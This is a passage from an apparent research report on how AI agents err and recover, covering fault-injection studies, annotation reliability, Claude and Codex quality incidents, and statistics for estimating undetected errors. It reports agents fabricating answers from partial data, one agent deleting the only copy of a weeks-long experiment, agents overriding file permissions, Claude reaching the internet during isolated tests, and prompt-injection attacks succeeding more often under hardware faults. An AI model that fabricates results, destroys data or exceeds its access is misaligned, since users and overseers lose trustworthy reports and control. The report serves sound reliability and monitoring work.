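Substituting the second equation into the first gives

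mean time to failure = (r + b)/(qb) + 1/b

Suppose agent 1 has q = 0.02, r = 0.45 and b = 0.05, while agent 2 has q = 0.04, r = 0.95 and b = 0.05 (invented values). The formula gives 500 + 20 = 520 steps for both, although agent 2 makes errors twice as often.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the run fails | 10 | 20 |
| Average time between errors | 50 steps | 25 steps |
| Average time contaminated after each error | 2 steps | 1 step |
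| Total time contaminated | 20 steps | 20 steps |

An overseer who inspected random steps could not tell the agents apart either, because each spends about 4% of its steps in a contaminated state. The overseer would have to count separate errors to see the difference.

As with versions A and B, the damage depends on how recovery weakens.

| Change | Agent 1's mean time to failure | Agent 2's mean time to failure |
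|---|---|---|
| None | 520 steps | 520 steps |
| r halves in both | 295 steps | 283 steps |
| r falls to 0.2 in both | 270 steps | 145 steps |
| r falls by 0.4 in both | 120 steps | 320 steps |
| No recovery | 70 steps | 45 steps |

Agent 2 is much worse off if an outside limit, such as a slower test system, reduces both agents to the same recovery rate. But if both recovery rates fall by 0.4, agent 1 recovers from almost no errors, while agent 2 still recovers from most. The underlying error rate is therefore not enough to predict which agent will fail sooner.

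The model assumes that r and b do not depend on an error's age or type. The runs Zhao and colleagues studied do not fit this assumption well, since some decisive errors left no time for recovery and others left more than ten steps. The model also leaves out the end of the task. A run that stops while contaminated may deliver a wrong result that looks right, even though it never reached the failed state.

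### How far to trust the labels

All the figures from real coding runs depend on someone's judgment about which steps were errors. Researchers usually test such judgments by having two people label the same runs and calculating Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Rahman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake. If both annotators found mistakes in about 45% of runs, they would have agreed on 89% of runs and disagreed on roughly 290. A third annotator settled the disagreements, but 290 is large compared with the 343 runs that the study counts as recoveries.

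Language models are worse at this work. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best model found the exact step in 27% of software runs and 32% of command-line runs, although its answer was often within three steps of the correct one. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact step in 7% and 25%, respectively.

The same model drafted the labels for Zhao and colleagues. Two people then checked the draft against the full trajectory of each failed run and agreed very closely, with a kappa of at least 0.94 for the three time points. Some of that agreement may come from the draft if both started from it. Zhao and colleagues also describe this double-checking only for failed runs, whereas the 71% comes from successful ones.

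Wang and colleagues took all their labels from Claude and do not report how often human annotators agreed with each other. As a partial check, they compared the step where Claude said the error began with the step that people had previously marked as decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 59% of 88 runs. Some disagreement is natural, because a false belief can enter a plan several steps before an agent acts on it.

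Hindsight can also bias the labels. Li and colleagues labelled failed runs by working backwards from the failed test to the decision that caused it. In successful runs, which have no failed test, they looked for steps that were redundant or that the agent later undid. An annotator who knows that a run failed will search for a cause, but might regard the same step in a successful run as harmless exploration. Annotators would then undercount repaired errors and underestimate recovery rates.

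One way to measure this effect would be to hide the outcome from the annotators. Zhao and colleagues did this with a language model, which read only the beginning of each run and judged whether recovery was still possible. When the model flagged a run as beyond recovery, it was right 82% of the time, but it flagged at most 29% of such runs. People might do better, but the result suggests that many errors are obvious only to someone who knows how the run ended.

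The choice of runs can instead inflate the figures. Li and colleagues removed successful runs of fewer than ten steps from their dataset, which cut it from 5,284 runs to 3,326. Short runs leave little opportunity for errors, so any later study that kept this filter would overestimate the share of successful runs that contain errors.

Labels can also miss serious harm. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to search their runs for unsafe actions, and it flagged 65. More than half were in steps that people had labeled correct. In one run that the benchmark counted as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks.

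## Injecting faults into AI agents, 2026

In 2026 several groups tested AI agents by injecting faults, mostly into the agents' tool responses. Researchers who inject a fault know what went wrong and when, whereas anyone labeling errors in a trajectory has to judge which steps were wrong. Researchers can also run the same task without the fault for comparison.

### How to inject a fault into an agent

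An agent's requests reach its tools through software, so researchers can insert a small program in between. The program normally forwards each request and passes back the tool's response. When a request meets a chosen condition, such as being the first attempt to read a certain file, the program returns an error message, half the data or a wrong number instead.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) keeps the faulty run as close as possible to a clean one. It first runs the agent with working tools and records every response. It then reruns the agent on the recorded responses, with one changed. If the agent reacts by making a request that is not in the recording, the real tool answers it.

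Agents can also fail by chance without an injected fault, so Kraishan ran tasks twice without one and judged recovery against how well those two runs agreed.

Recovery depends heavily on whether the fault persists when the agent retries and whether the agent can see it. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on all four combinations of these conditions using ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks. An agent could recover by retrying, switching to another tool, or stopping if the task had become impossible. The table shows average recovery rates when the prompt warned that tools might fail.

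| | A retry fixes the fault | The fault persists |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Plausible but wrong response | 28% | 18% |

The first column shows the effect of visibility most clearly, because a simple retry would have fixed both kinds of fault. Agents that got a plausible response often had no reason to retry.

The warning made a large difference for some models. When the faults were plausible and a retry would fix them, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 7% of tasks under the normal prompt and 43% with the warning. If an agent's everyday prompt has no such warning, a test that includes one will therefore overestimate how well the agent handles faults.

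### Correct, fabricated and honest answers

The agent that reported $32,000 in revenue after reading half a table was working in RetryRealistic, the test environment of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. The environment has real files, databases and access restrictions, and a local web server. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven across its 30 tasks, and each task has a second way to reach the right answer if a tool fails.

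The researchers injected nine types of fault. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, each retry had a 50% chance of success. The other six types persisted, so the agent had to work around the fault or report it. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with an injected fault, three for each suitable pairing of task and fault.

A language model then compared each final answer with the known correct one and classified it as correct, an honest failure or a fabrication. Correct answers included those the agent reached through a workaround. In an honest failure, the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. In a fabrication, which is a silent failure, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Fabrications included values the agent had not invented, such as $32,000, which was the correct sum of the rows it had received.

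| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often, a difference that a success rate alone would not reveal. The three categories are fairly easy to apply. Two language models that graded the same sample of runs agreed with a kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.58 when they classified the agent's behaviour, for example as a retry loop or a drift away from the goal.

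The type of fault mattered even more than the choice of agent.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Malformed data | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Timeout | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| Locked database | 55% | 6% | 39% |
| No permission to read a file | 7% | 15% | 78% |

Partial data caused far more silent failures than the missing permission, even though agents succeeded more often with partial data. Agents hardly ever got past the missing permission, which might make it the fault an overseer worries about most, but they usually reported the failure.

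Agents usually accepted partial or malformed data from a tool. In 91% of runs with such data, the agent repeated the request at most once, and 28% of those runs ended in a fabrication. To test whether the content of the response caused the fabrications, the researchers kept the request the same and varied only the tool's response. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs after partial data and in 16% after a message that the data were unavailable. The difference was 25 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4 and about four for Llama 3.1 8B.

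Agents that retried a failing request three or more times fabricated in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that retried at most once. This difference does not show that retrying prevents fabrication, because the group that retried at most once includes the runs in which a tool returned partial data. Those runs had the highest fabrication rate, and they count as having no failed request to retry because the tool gave no error message. When a tool denied access, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs however often they retried.

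Written reasoning seems to help agents notice bad data. Without it, they answered correctly just as often, but fabrications rose from 17% to 26% of all runs. Telling agents never to make up a value reduced fabrications to 14% overall, but did not reduce them when the data was partial and the agent did not know that anything was missing.

Recovery also depended on whether the agents could change a file's permissions, which the researchers normally prevented. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after a permission fault rose from 10% to 82%. However, an operator may not want an agent to override access controls.

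### A monitor that checks the answer

The researchers also tested a monitor, a second program that could send an answer back for one revision. It used ordinary code to check whether the main values in the answer appeared in any tool's output, and to recalculate sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent had received. A stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked whether the answer addressed the right question. It also advised the agent during the run after an error appeared.

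An early version of the monitor only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. The later version raised correct answers from 46% to 56% of runs and cut fabrications from 17% to 11%. Some of this gain may come from the stronger model's advice, because the monitor called that model an average of 6.4 times per run, while the agents took 11 steps.

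With partial data, the monitor reduced fabrications only from 38% to 32%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, because it responded only to visible errors. Recalculating the total would not have caught the $32,000 either, because the sum matched the rows the agent had. The monitor would have needed independent information, such as the number of rows in the full table.

### Runs with nothing to recover from

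A fault fires only if the agent makes the request that triggers it. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never did. In another 84, the partial-data fault fired but changed nothing, for example because the tool's response had only one row. The percentages above include these 202 runs, although the agents had nothing to recover from.

Agents answered correctly in about 958 of the 2,100 runs. If those include all 202 runs without a real fault, the agents recovered from 756 of 1,898 faults, or 40%. If they include none of them, the agents recovered from 958, or 50%. The reported rate of 46% could therefore be too high or too low.

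The uncertainty is larger for partial data. About 124 of the 324 runs ended in a fabrication, which gives the 38% in the table. But the agent received degraded data in only 223 of the 324 runs. If all the fabrications happened in those 223, the rate among them was 56%. Any fabrications in the other 101 runs had a different cause.

Excluding runs without a fault only partly solves the problem, because an agent's behavior partly determines whether it encounters one. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe et al., 2026) reports that 55 of the 450 runs meant to have a fault had none. Faults reduced the average task score by 60% with these runs included and by 67% without them. In 29 of the 55, the agent used no tools. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Excluding such runs discards cases where the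 agent avoided the fault, whether by good judgment or by guessing.

ToolMaze reduces this problem in tasks with several interchangeable tools by attaching the fault to whichever one the agent tries first. It also calculates recovery rates only from runs in which the agent encountered the fault.

Claims about why an agent failed need an even smaller denominator. Suppose a tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation, but the reservation is the same as before. An agent that reads the reservation and still tells the customer that the flight has changed has ignored evidence, while an agent that tells the customer before reading the reservation did not yet have that evidence. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 runs in which an agent relied on false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. In only 17 did the evidence appear before the agent first used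 the information. Both agents misinform the customer, but a reminder to check before reporting would probably help only the second.

### Bit flips in the model

Faults can also occur in the hardware that runs the model, as they do in training clusters. Rubey and colleagues flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight (a number the model uses in its calculations) and left it damaged for the whole run. Across 6,814 runs, they compared more than 4,300 with this damage to more than 2,400 clean ones.

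On HomeBench, where a model writes commands for smart-home devices, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, while average output length rose by 51%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens (words or parts of words). Most of the added length came from some damaged models repeating a single token until they reached the length limit, rather than from extra repair work. Across all three benchmarks in the study, runs with this problem accounted for 96% of the additional tokens, and no agent recovered from it. HomeBench also allows only one response, so the model cannot see an error message and try again.

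Agents could repair their mistakes on AgentDojo, where they take several steps with tools. In runs where a damaged model wrote a malformed tool call, Qwen3.6-27B still completed the task 24% of the time, Qwen3.8-27B 26% and Granite 4.1 30B 3%. Some agents noticed that the call hadn't done what they intended. Others compared it with the tool's required format and corrected it. Qwen3.6-27B's output on AgentDojo rose by only 5.6%, so token counts would have been a poor way to estimate the number of repairs.

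AgentDojo also tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. The average success rate of these attacks hardly changed across many random faults. The researchers then chose one damaged weight that had made an attack succeed and repeated all the AgentDojo tests with it. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31% for the intact model, and in tests set in a Slack workspace their success rate rose from 57% to 92%. The agent completed 58% of ordinary tasks with the fault and 56% without it.

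This agent had lost part of its safety margin against attacks, but its task score did not show this. Because the researchers chose a fault that had already done harm, the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are. Many double bit flips would also be easier to notice in real hardware than in this experiment, since the usual error-correcting memory would detect them.

### What helps an agent recover

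Retries work well for visible faults and poorly for misleading data. In AgentCheck, Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. An agent could pass a scenario by reporting the fault, even if it did not finish the task. Each agent passed between 77 and 105 scenarios. On average, they passed 37 of 40 scenarios with faults such as timeouts and denied access, but only 19 of 40 with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or missing data. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10. They did not help with outdated data, where its score went from 4 to 3, because outdated data produce no error message to trigger a retry.

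A harness can instead diagnose the fault and choose a matching repair, such as a retry after a timeout or a new search when the data are out of date. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) reports that this approach completed 98.8% of runs, while retries alone completed 94.5%. Many of these runs contained no fault. The diagnosing harness recovered from a fault in 27.6% of all runs and failed in 1.2%, so its per-run coverage was about 96%. The retry-only harness recovered in 24.0% and failed in 5.5%, for a coverage of about 81%.

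Babu and Agrawal also had tools return wrong but plausible results. When no program verified the answers, 13% to 18% of results were silent failures, and the diagnosing harness did no better than the others. There were no silent failures with verification.

These figures are probably too favourable. The main experiments used simulated tools and no live language model, and the authors designed both the faults and the repairs for them. In a small test with a live model, every method completed every task. The diagnosing harness's advantage over plain retries also shrank as more attempts were allowed. With one attempt, the harness succeeded in 94% of runs and plain retries in 85%, but with five the figures were 100% and 99%.

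Asking an agent to reflect on its failures does not necessarily help. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) ran 1,280 simulated office and customer-service tasks. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), while one with an added reflection step recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). With so few faults, this gap could be due to chance. The counts include only explicit errors, so the recovery rates omit one of the hardest cases, in which a tool returns partial data.

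How agents are arranged also affects how well they tolerate faults. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three systems of cooperating agents. When they corrupted the plan, a system that worked through its steps in a fixed order solved as few as 44% of the tasks it had solved without faults. A system in which one agent reviewed the work and could send it back solved more than 89%.

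Counting only tasks that the system can normally solve keeps ordinary failures out of the score. But each system attempted each task only once, so luck can still distort the score. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of solving each task, and a fault has no effect. When the fault is injected, the system will solve only about half of the tasks it solved before, and the fault will seem to have caused the failures on the rest.

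### Do larger models tolerate faults better?

Five of the studies compare a larger or more capable model with a smaller, weaker or cheaper one.

| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | The larger model gave more correct answers (33% against 19%) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Six open models | A tenfold increase in size added 18 points to success without faults and 5 points to recovery |
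| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss 20B and 120B | No detectable difference in the share of the normal score that each kept |
| Gupta | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o cost 82 times as much and was no more reliable |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 did better with invented facts (45% against 23%) and worse with an instruction to trust another agent (6% against 71%) |

The larger Llama model may be better at the tasks even without faults. To account for this, Iannillo and colleagues divided each model's score with faults by its score without them. The average ratios were almost identical, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could have a real advantage that the experiment did not detect.

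GPT-5's low score also reflects how reliably it follows instructions, which makes a model do worse when the instruction itself is the fault. Jia and colleagues told the reviewing agent to trust another agent's work without checking it, and then inserted errors into that work. GPT-5 usually obeyed, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and found the errors.

Larger models probably recover more often in absolute terms, but these studies do not establish that they lose less of their normal performance when a fault occurs. By late 2026, newer models had overtaken the strongest ones tested.

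### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

Most of these researchers chose the mix of faults themselves, and coverage measured with one mix does not carry over to another. Iannillo and colleagues tried to base their mix on evidence. They collected public discussion threads about tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, from 1,774 open-source projects. They used a language model to sort 57,240 threads, and it classified 14,829 as describing a failure.

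Of the failures that could be fully classified, 71% involved an error message, 19% wrong or malformed data, and 10% a delayed or missing response. In 91% of cases the fault persisted, in 8% it came and went, and in under 1% it was brief. The researchers' program, MCP-Injector, then drew faults in these proportions.

Public threads are a biased sample. Someone whose request succeeds on the second attempt has little reason to report a problem, so the threads probably greatly underrepresent brief faults. They also omit wrong data that nobody noticed. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe their mix of faults as a stress test. MCP-Injector does not imitate truncated or partly missing data, the type of fault that caused the most fabrication in RetryRealistic.

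The choice of mix can change a result considerably. The next table applies the four average recovery rates from ToolMaze to three mixes. The calculation for the public threads leaves out delayed and missing responses and assumes that a retry fixes any fault that comes and goes.

| Mix of faults | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of all four types | 41% |
| Public threads | 37% |
| 80% errors that a retry fixes, the rest split equally (invented) | 71% |

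A realistic mix of faults can also change during the experiment. Persistent wrong data made up 12.5% of the mix that MCP-Injector drew from, but 29% of the faults that fired. Faults that came and went made up 8% of the mix, but only 0.3% of the faults that fired. Agents that received an error message often stopped using tools, whereas agents that received plausible wrong data kept making requests and got more wrong data. Two agents tested with the same settings can therefore face different mixes of faults.

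Researchers can't get an underlying error rate from the threads either. A bug that breaks every request and one that breaks one in a million may each produce one thread, and nobody opens a thread for a request that works. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark described in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), instead runs agents on live tool servers, which produce real faults such as rejected requests and mismatched data formats. Researchers don't have to guess the mix of faults for those servers. However, they can't repeat a run with the fault removed, and they may not know that a plausible response was wrong.

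## Estimating an agent's error rates and detecting slow decline

Faults in a live AI service are real and occur in their natural proportions, but the operator first has to notice them. Between August and early September 2025, three software bugs lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude is good at recovering from isolated mistakes.

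### Declines that the tests missed

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes the three bugs. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 5 August it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had far more trouble than others.

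The second bug occasionally made very unlikely symbols likely, so that a Thai or Chinese character could appear in an English answer.

The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a chip. A model picks each word from a list of the most probable ones, and the bug could remove the most probable word from that list. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround because words occasionally went missing at one setting, and this also hid the deeper compiler bug. They removed the workaround on 26 August 2025, believing that they had fixed the cause. The compiler bug then damaged answers from Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably from other models.

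Anthropic wrote that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations, and at first nobody connected the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's server change. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

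Anthropic then developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and decided to run tests continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a critic, Mike Hearn, who was surprised that the company seemed to have no unit tests (small automatic tests of single pieces of code) and planned to rely even more on evaluations. His point applies to any system that repairs itself, because a unit test can catch a bug at its source, before the model compensates for it.

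Another decline followed in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes, all in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten waiting times | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
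| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic did not name self-repair as a reason its tests had missed the problems. The deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from most staff. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

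A drop of that size is hard to detect from success rates. If success falls from 80% to 77%, a comparison needs about 2,900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing error rates can take far fewer runs. In the opening example, versions A and B make errors in 2% and 8% of tasks, and about 200 runs of each would be enough to distinguish them. They fail equally often, so no number of runs would distinguish them by failure rate.

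The deletion bug did show up in costs. Each deletion forced the system to reprocess text it had stored for reuse, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits early.

Since then, Anthropic has asked more of its staff to use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It tests every change to the instructions on a broad set of tasks for each model and measures the effect of each line by removing it. It also planned to gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence. Anthropic's guide to testing agents warns that teams without evaluations have to wait for users to complain. In both cases, the company had evaluations and still learned of the decline from complaints.

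### Defining and logging errors

To estimate error rates, an operator first has to choose a unit. The same misrouting bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud, and about 30% of Claude Code users at least once. For most agents, the task is the best unit for failures because users care about whole tasks, while steps are better for finding where errors begin.

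The operator also has to define what counts as an error. Two studies found errors in 71% and 30% of successful coding runs, and different definitions probably explain most of that gap. The operator should count errors that produce a message separately from those that don't.

The harness should then log every attempt, the reason for it, its outcome and its cost. OpenAI's Codex team could have used such a log in October 2025, when users complained that its coding agent had got worse although the main product metrics showed no decline. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the team found no single large cause. But when engineers read sessions users had reported, they found the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. Sometimes it could not apply a change to a file, so it deleted and recreated the file. The agent was also summarising its own history more often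 to save space, and its performance fell with each summary in a session.

The log should include fallbacks, where software switches to a second-best method. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a problem that remained after OpenAI's investigation. Starting with a release on 1 October 2025, some commands that Codex ran received different settings from those in the user's command line. The system then fell back without an obvious error message, and users noticed at most that it felt slow. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release. If the software had logged each fallback, engineers could have counted them from the first day.

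### Checking a sample of results

To find silent failures, the operator still has to compare a random sample of final results with the ground truth, and can't rely on the agent's report that it finished. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, mentions a model that submitted work in every trial but had solved only 44% of the tasks according to an outside check.

Suppose an agent completes 2,000 runs and people check a random 400 of them. They find eight wrong results, or 2%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 4%, so the 2,000 runs could contain from 20 to 80 wrong results. If the sample contained no wrong results, the error rate could still be as high as 3/400, or 0.75%.

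Random sampling is inefficient for testing a detector because most runs contain nothing to detect. In an example from Jarmak, 20 of 1,000 items have a defect. A random sample of 100 items contains about two of them, so missing one lowers measured detection coverage by 50 percentage points. Stratified sampling, with extra runs from suspicious groups, helps here as it does in fault injection.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

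With two imperfect detectors, we can estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose that each of the 2,000 runs contains at most one error. Detector A, a program that searches the logs, flags 240 runs. Detector B, a language model that reads the trajectories, flags 200. Both detectors flag 120 of the same runs, and people confirm that every flag is a real error. Together the detectors have found 240 + 200 − 120 = 320 errors.

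Detector A found 120 of the 200 errors on B's list, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all errors, its 240 errors imply a total of 400:

estimated errors = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 240 × 200 / 120 = 400

About 80 errors are therefore on neither list. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

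Now suppose that a check of all 2,000 results finds 40 wrong ones. The underlying error rate is 400/2,000, or 20%, the end-to-end failure rate is 2%, and coverage is 360/400, or 90%. This coverage figure counts harmless errors as repaired, so the operator should exclude them where possible. Using only the 320 known errors, coverage would seem to be 280/320, or 87.5%. Missing some repaired errors makes repair look slightly less effective than it is, but it also understates the number of failures that would occur without repair, giving 320 instead of 400.

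The standard error of the estimate is about 16, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 370 to 430. That interval is valid only if the flags are correct and the detectors miss errors independently.

False alarms make the estimate too high, so people need to confirm the flags first. If 20 flags on each list had been false and none of those were on both lists, the correct figure would be 220 × 180 / 120 = 330.

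Detectors that miss the same errors make the estimate too low. Suppose the runs contain 600 errors, and 200 of them are plausible wrong values that neither detector can detect. The detectors still flag 240 and 200 runs, with 120 in common, and the estimate is still 400 because the 200 missed errors don't change any of the three counts.

The same bias arises if some errors are merely harder to find. Suppose there are 600 errors, half easy to find and half hard. Each detector finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, independently of the other.

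| | Found by each detector | Found by both | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 240 | 192 | 300 | 300 |
| Hard errors | 60 | 12 | 300 | 300 |
| All errors together | 300 | 204 | 441 | 600 |

A list of mostly easy errors makes the other detector look better than it is. Estimating each class of error separately and adding the results removes the bias, but only if the operator knows which classes to separate.

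Real detectors can be much more alike than these. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested two statistical monitors on 1,002 agent runs with injected faults. Only the first monitor caught 273 of the failures, only the second caught 57, both caught 372, and neither caught 300. The formula gives 645 × 429 / 372, or about 744 failures in total. That is about 42 more than the 702 the monitors found, but they had actually missed 300. Both monitors used the same measurements of each run, so both missed any fault that left those measurements unchanged.

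Detectors with opposite strengths instead make the estimate too high. If one finds mainly repeated actions and the other mainly false statements, their lists hardly overlap. A high agreement rate can also mislead, since two graders that passed everything would always agree. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders agree on 90 of 100 items. Each fails ten items, but only five are the same, so by the overlap formula about 20 items deserve to fail.

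The operator can test the estimate by reading a random sample of the runs that neither detector flagged. If 80 of these 1,680 runs contain errors, a sample of 168 should include about eight of them. If the true total across all runs, flagged and unflagged, is 600, the sample should include about 28. This test finds only errors that a careful reader can recognise, but it doesn't require the two detectors to be independent.

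### Seeding known errors

An operator can also measure a detector's coverage by seeding copies of past runs with known errors. Suppose the operator adds 100 errors and Detector A finds 90. Its 240 real finds would then imply 240/0.9, or about 267, real errors in total. But the two detectors have already confirmed 320, so the seeded errors must have been easier to find than the real ones.

Dubey shows that an untested assumption about a detector can be badly wrong. Dubey first assumed that a language model acting as judge would detect 90% of problems and raise a false alarm in 2% of cases without one. On 161 labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 55% of problems and raised false alarms in 5% of cases without one. To save money, Dubey had planned to call the judge only when a cheap monitor flagged a possible problem, and expected this to keep 82% of the detections that judging every step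 would provide. With the measured rates, the expected share fell to 43%.

If nobody can confirm every flag, the measured rates can be used to correct the count:

error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection coverage − false-alarm rate)

If this judge flags 302 of 2,000 runs, or 15.1%, the corrected error rate is (0.151 − 0.052) / (0.548 − 0.052), or 20%. But the false-alarm rate has a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 13%. At 2% the formula gives an error rate of 25%, and at 13% it gives 5%. With so few labelled examples, the correction is too uncertain to be very useful, and confirming the flags by hand would help more than running the judge on more data.

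Operators should measure detection coverage separately for each class of error. Dubey's judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases with corrupted data. An operator who seeded only goal drift would have concluded that the judge was nearly perfect.

Past incidents can also serve as seeds. Anthropic searched a large set of transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during security tests that were supposed to be isolated. A first scan looked for signs such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found all four incidents that the company already knew of and no others that were similar or worse. This is reassuring, but a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests by the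 same outside partner, so the result is weak evidence of how well the search detects other kinds of incidents.

### Running without repair

The most direct test is to switch repair off and count the failures. The operator should do this on copies of real tasks, with no access to customers' data, and assign tasks at random to runs with and without retries.

The result can still be far from the underlying error rate, because an agent may behave differently without retries. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks have a timeout. With retries on, the harness fixes 90, the model works around eight of the others, and two tasks fail. With retries off, all 100 timeouts reach the model. If it works around 80 of them, 20 tasks fail. An operator who counted only those failures would estimate an underlying error rate of 2%, when the true rate is 10%. Switching off retries measures how much the system depends on them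 while its other repair layers are still in place.

Other changes in behaviour can distort the comparison. An agent that gets an error message may give up early and so avoid errors it would have made later. Removing retries also reduces load, so fewer requests may time out.

Restarting from a saved point in the same run avoids part of this problem. Dubey used automatic checks to find runs with wrong results, returned each one to the last step where the agent gathered facts, and continued from there in several ways. The runs being compared were therefore identical up to that point.

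| What the agent received on the second try | Failed runs recovered |
|---|---|
| No new information | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the failed check and the details | 36% |
| Only the name of the failed check | 45% |

The first row shows how much of the improvement comes from chance. With the method in the last row, success across all 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%, and no correct run became wrong. Only this method was clearly better than chance after a correction for testing five methods. The details did not seem to help, even though they included the correct total in 26 of 55 cases.

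### Charts that reveal slow decline

These estimates describe one period. To detect a decline, the operator has to repeat them or track a simpler measure every day. An alert threshold on the daily number of repairs will catch a sudden jump but may miss a small, lasting increase. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations and signals a change when their total is too large to be likely by chance.

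Suppose an agent normally makes 40 repairs per 1,000 tasks and completes 1,000 tasks a day. If repairs are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about √40, or 6.3. The operator subtracts the normal level and an allowance of half a standard deviation, about 3, and keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's repairs − 43)

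The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds five standard deviations, or about 32. The example below uses invented daily counts, with average repairs rising from 40 to about 46 a day.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 46 | 51 | 40 | 48 | 44 | 52 | 41 | 47 | 45 | 46 | 49 |
| Total | 3 | 11 | 8 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 27 | 30 | 36 |

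The alarm comes on day 11, although no single day looks unusual. A daily limit of three standard deviations, or 59 repairs, would take about four weeks on average to detect the same increase. In normal operation, it would also raise a false alarm about once a year, while the chart would raise one roughly every two years. Real faults often come in bursts, so the operator should estimate the standard deviation from past data instead of using the square root.

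Repairs, attempts and cost per task each need a chart, because a problem can show up in one and not the others. A model that works around a problem within its reasoning makes no extra requests, but it writes more text and costs more. The deletion bug in Claude Code might have shown up on a cost chart before anyone noticed that Claude had become forgetful. The repair chart should also trigger an alarm when repairs fall, because they can fall when the detector that triggers them breaks, and silent failures then rise.

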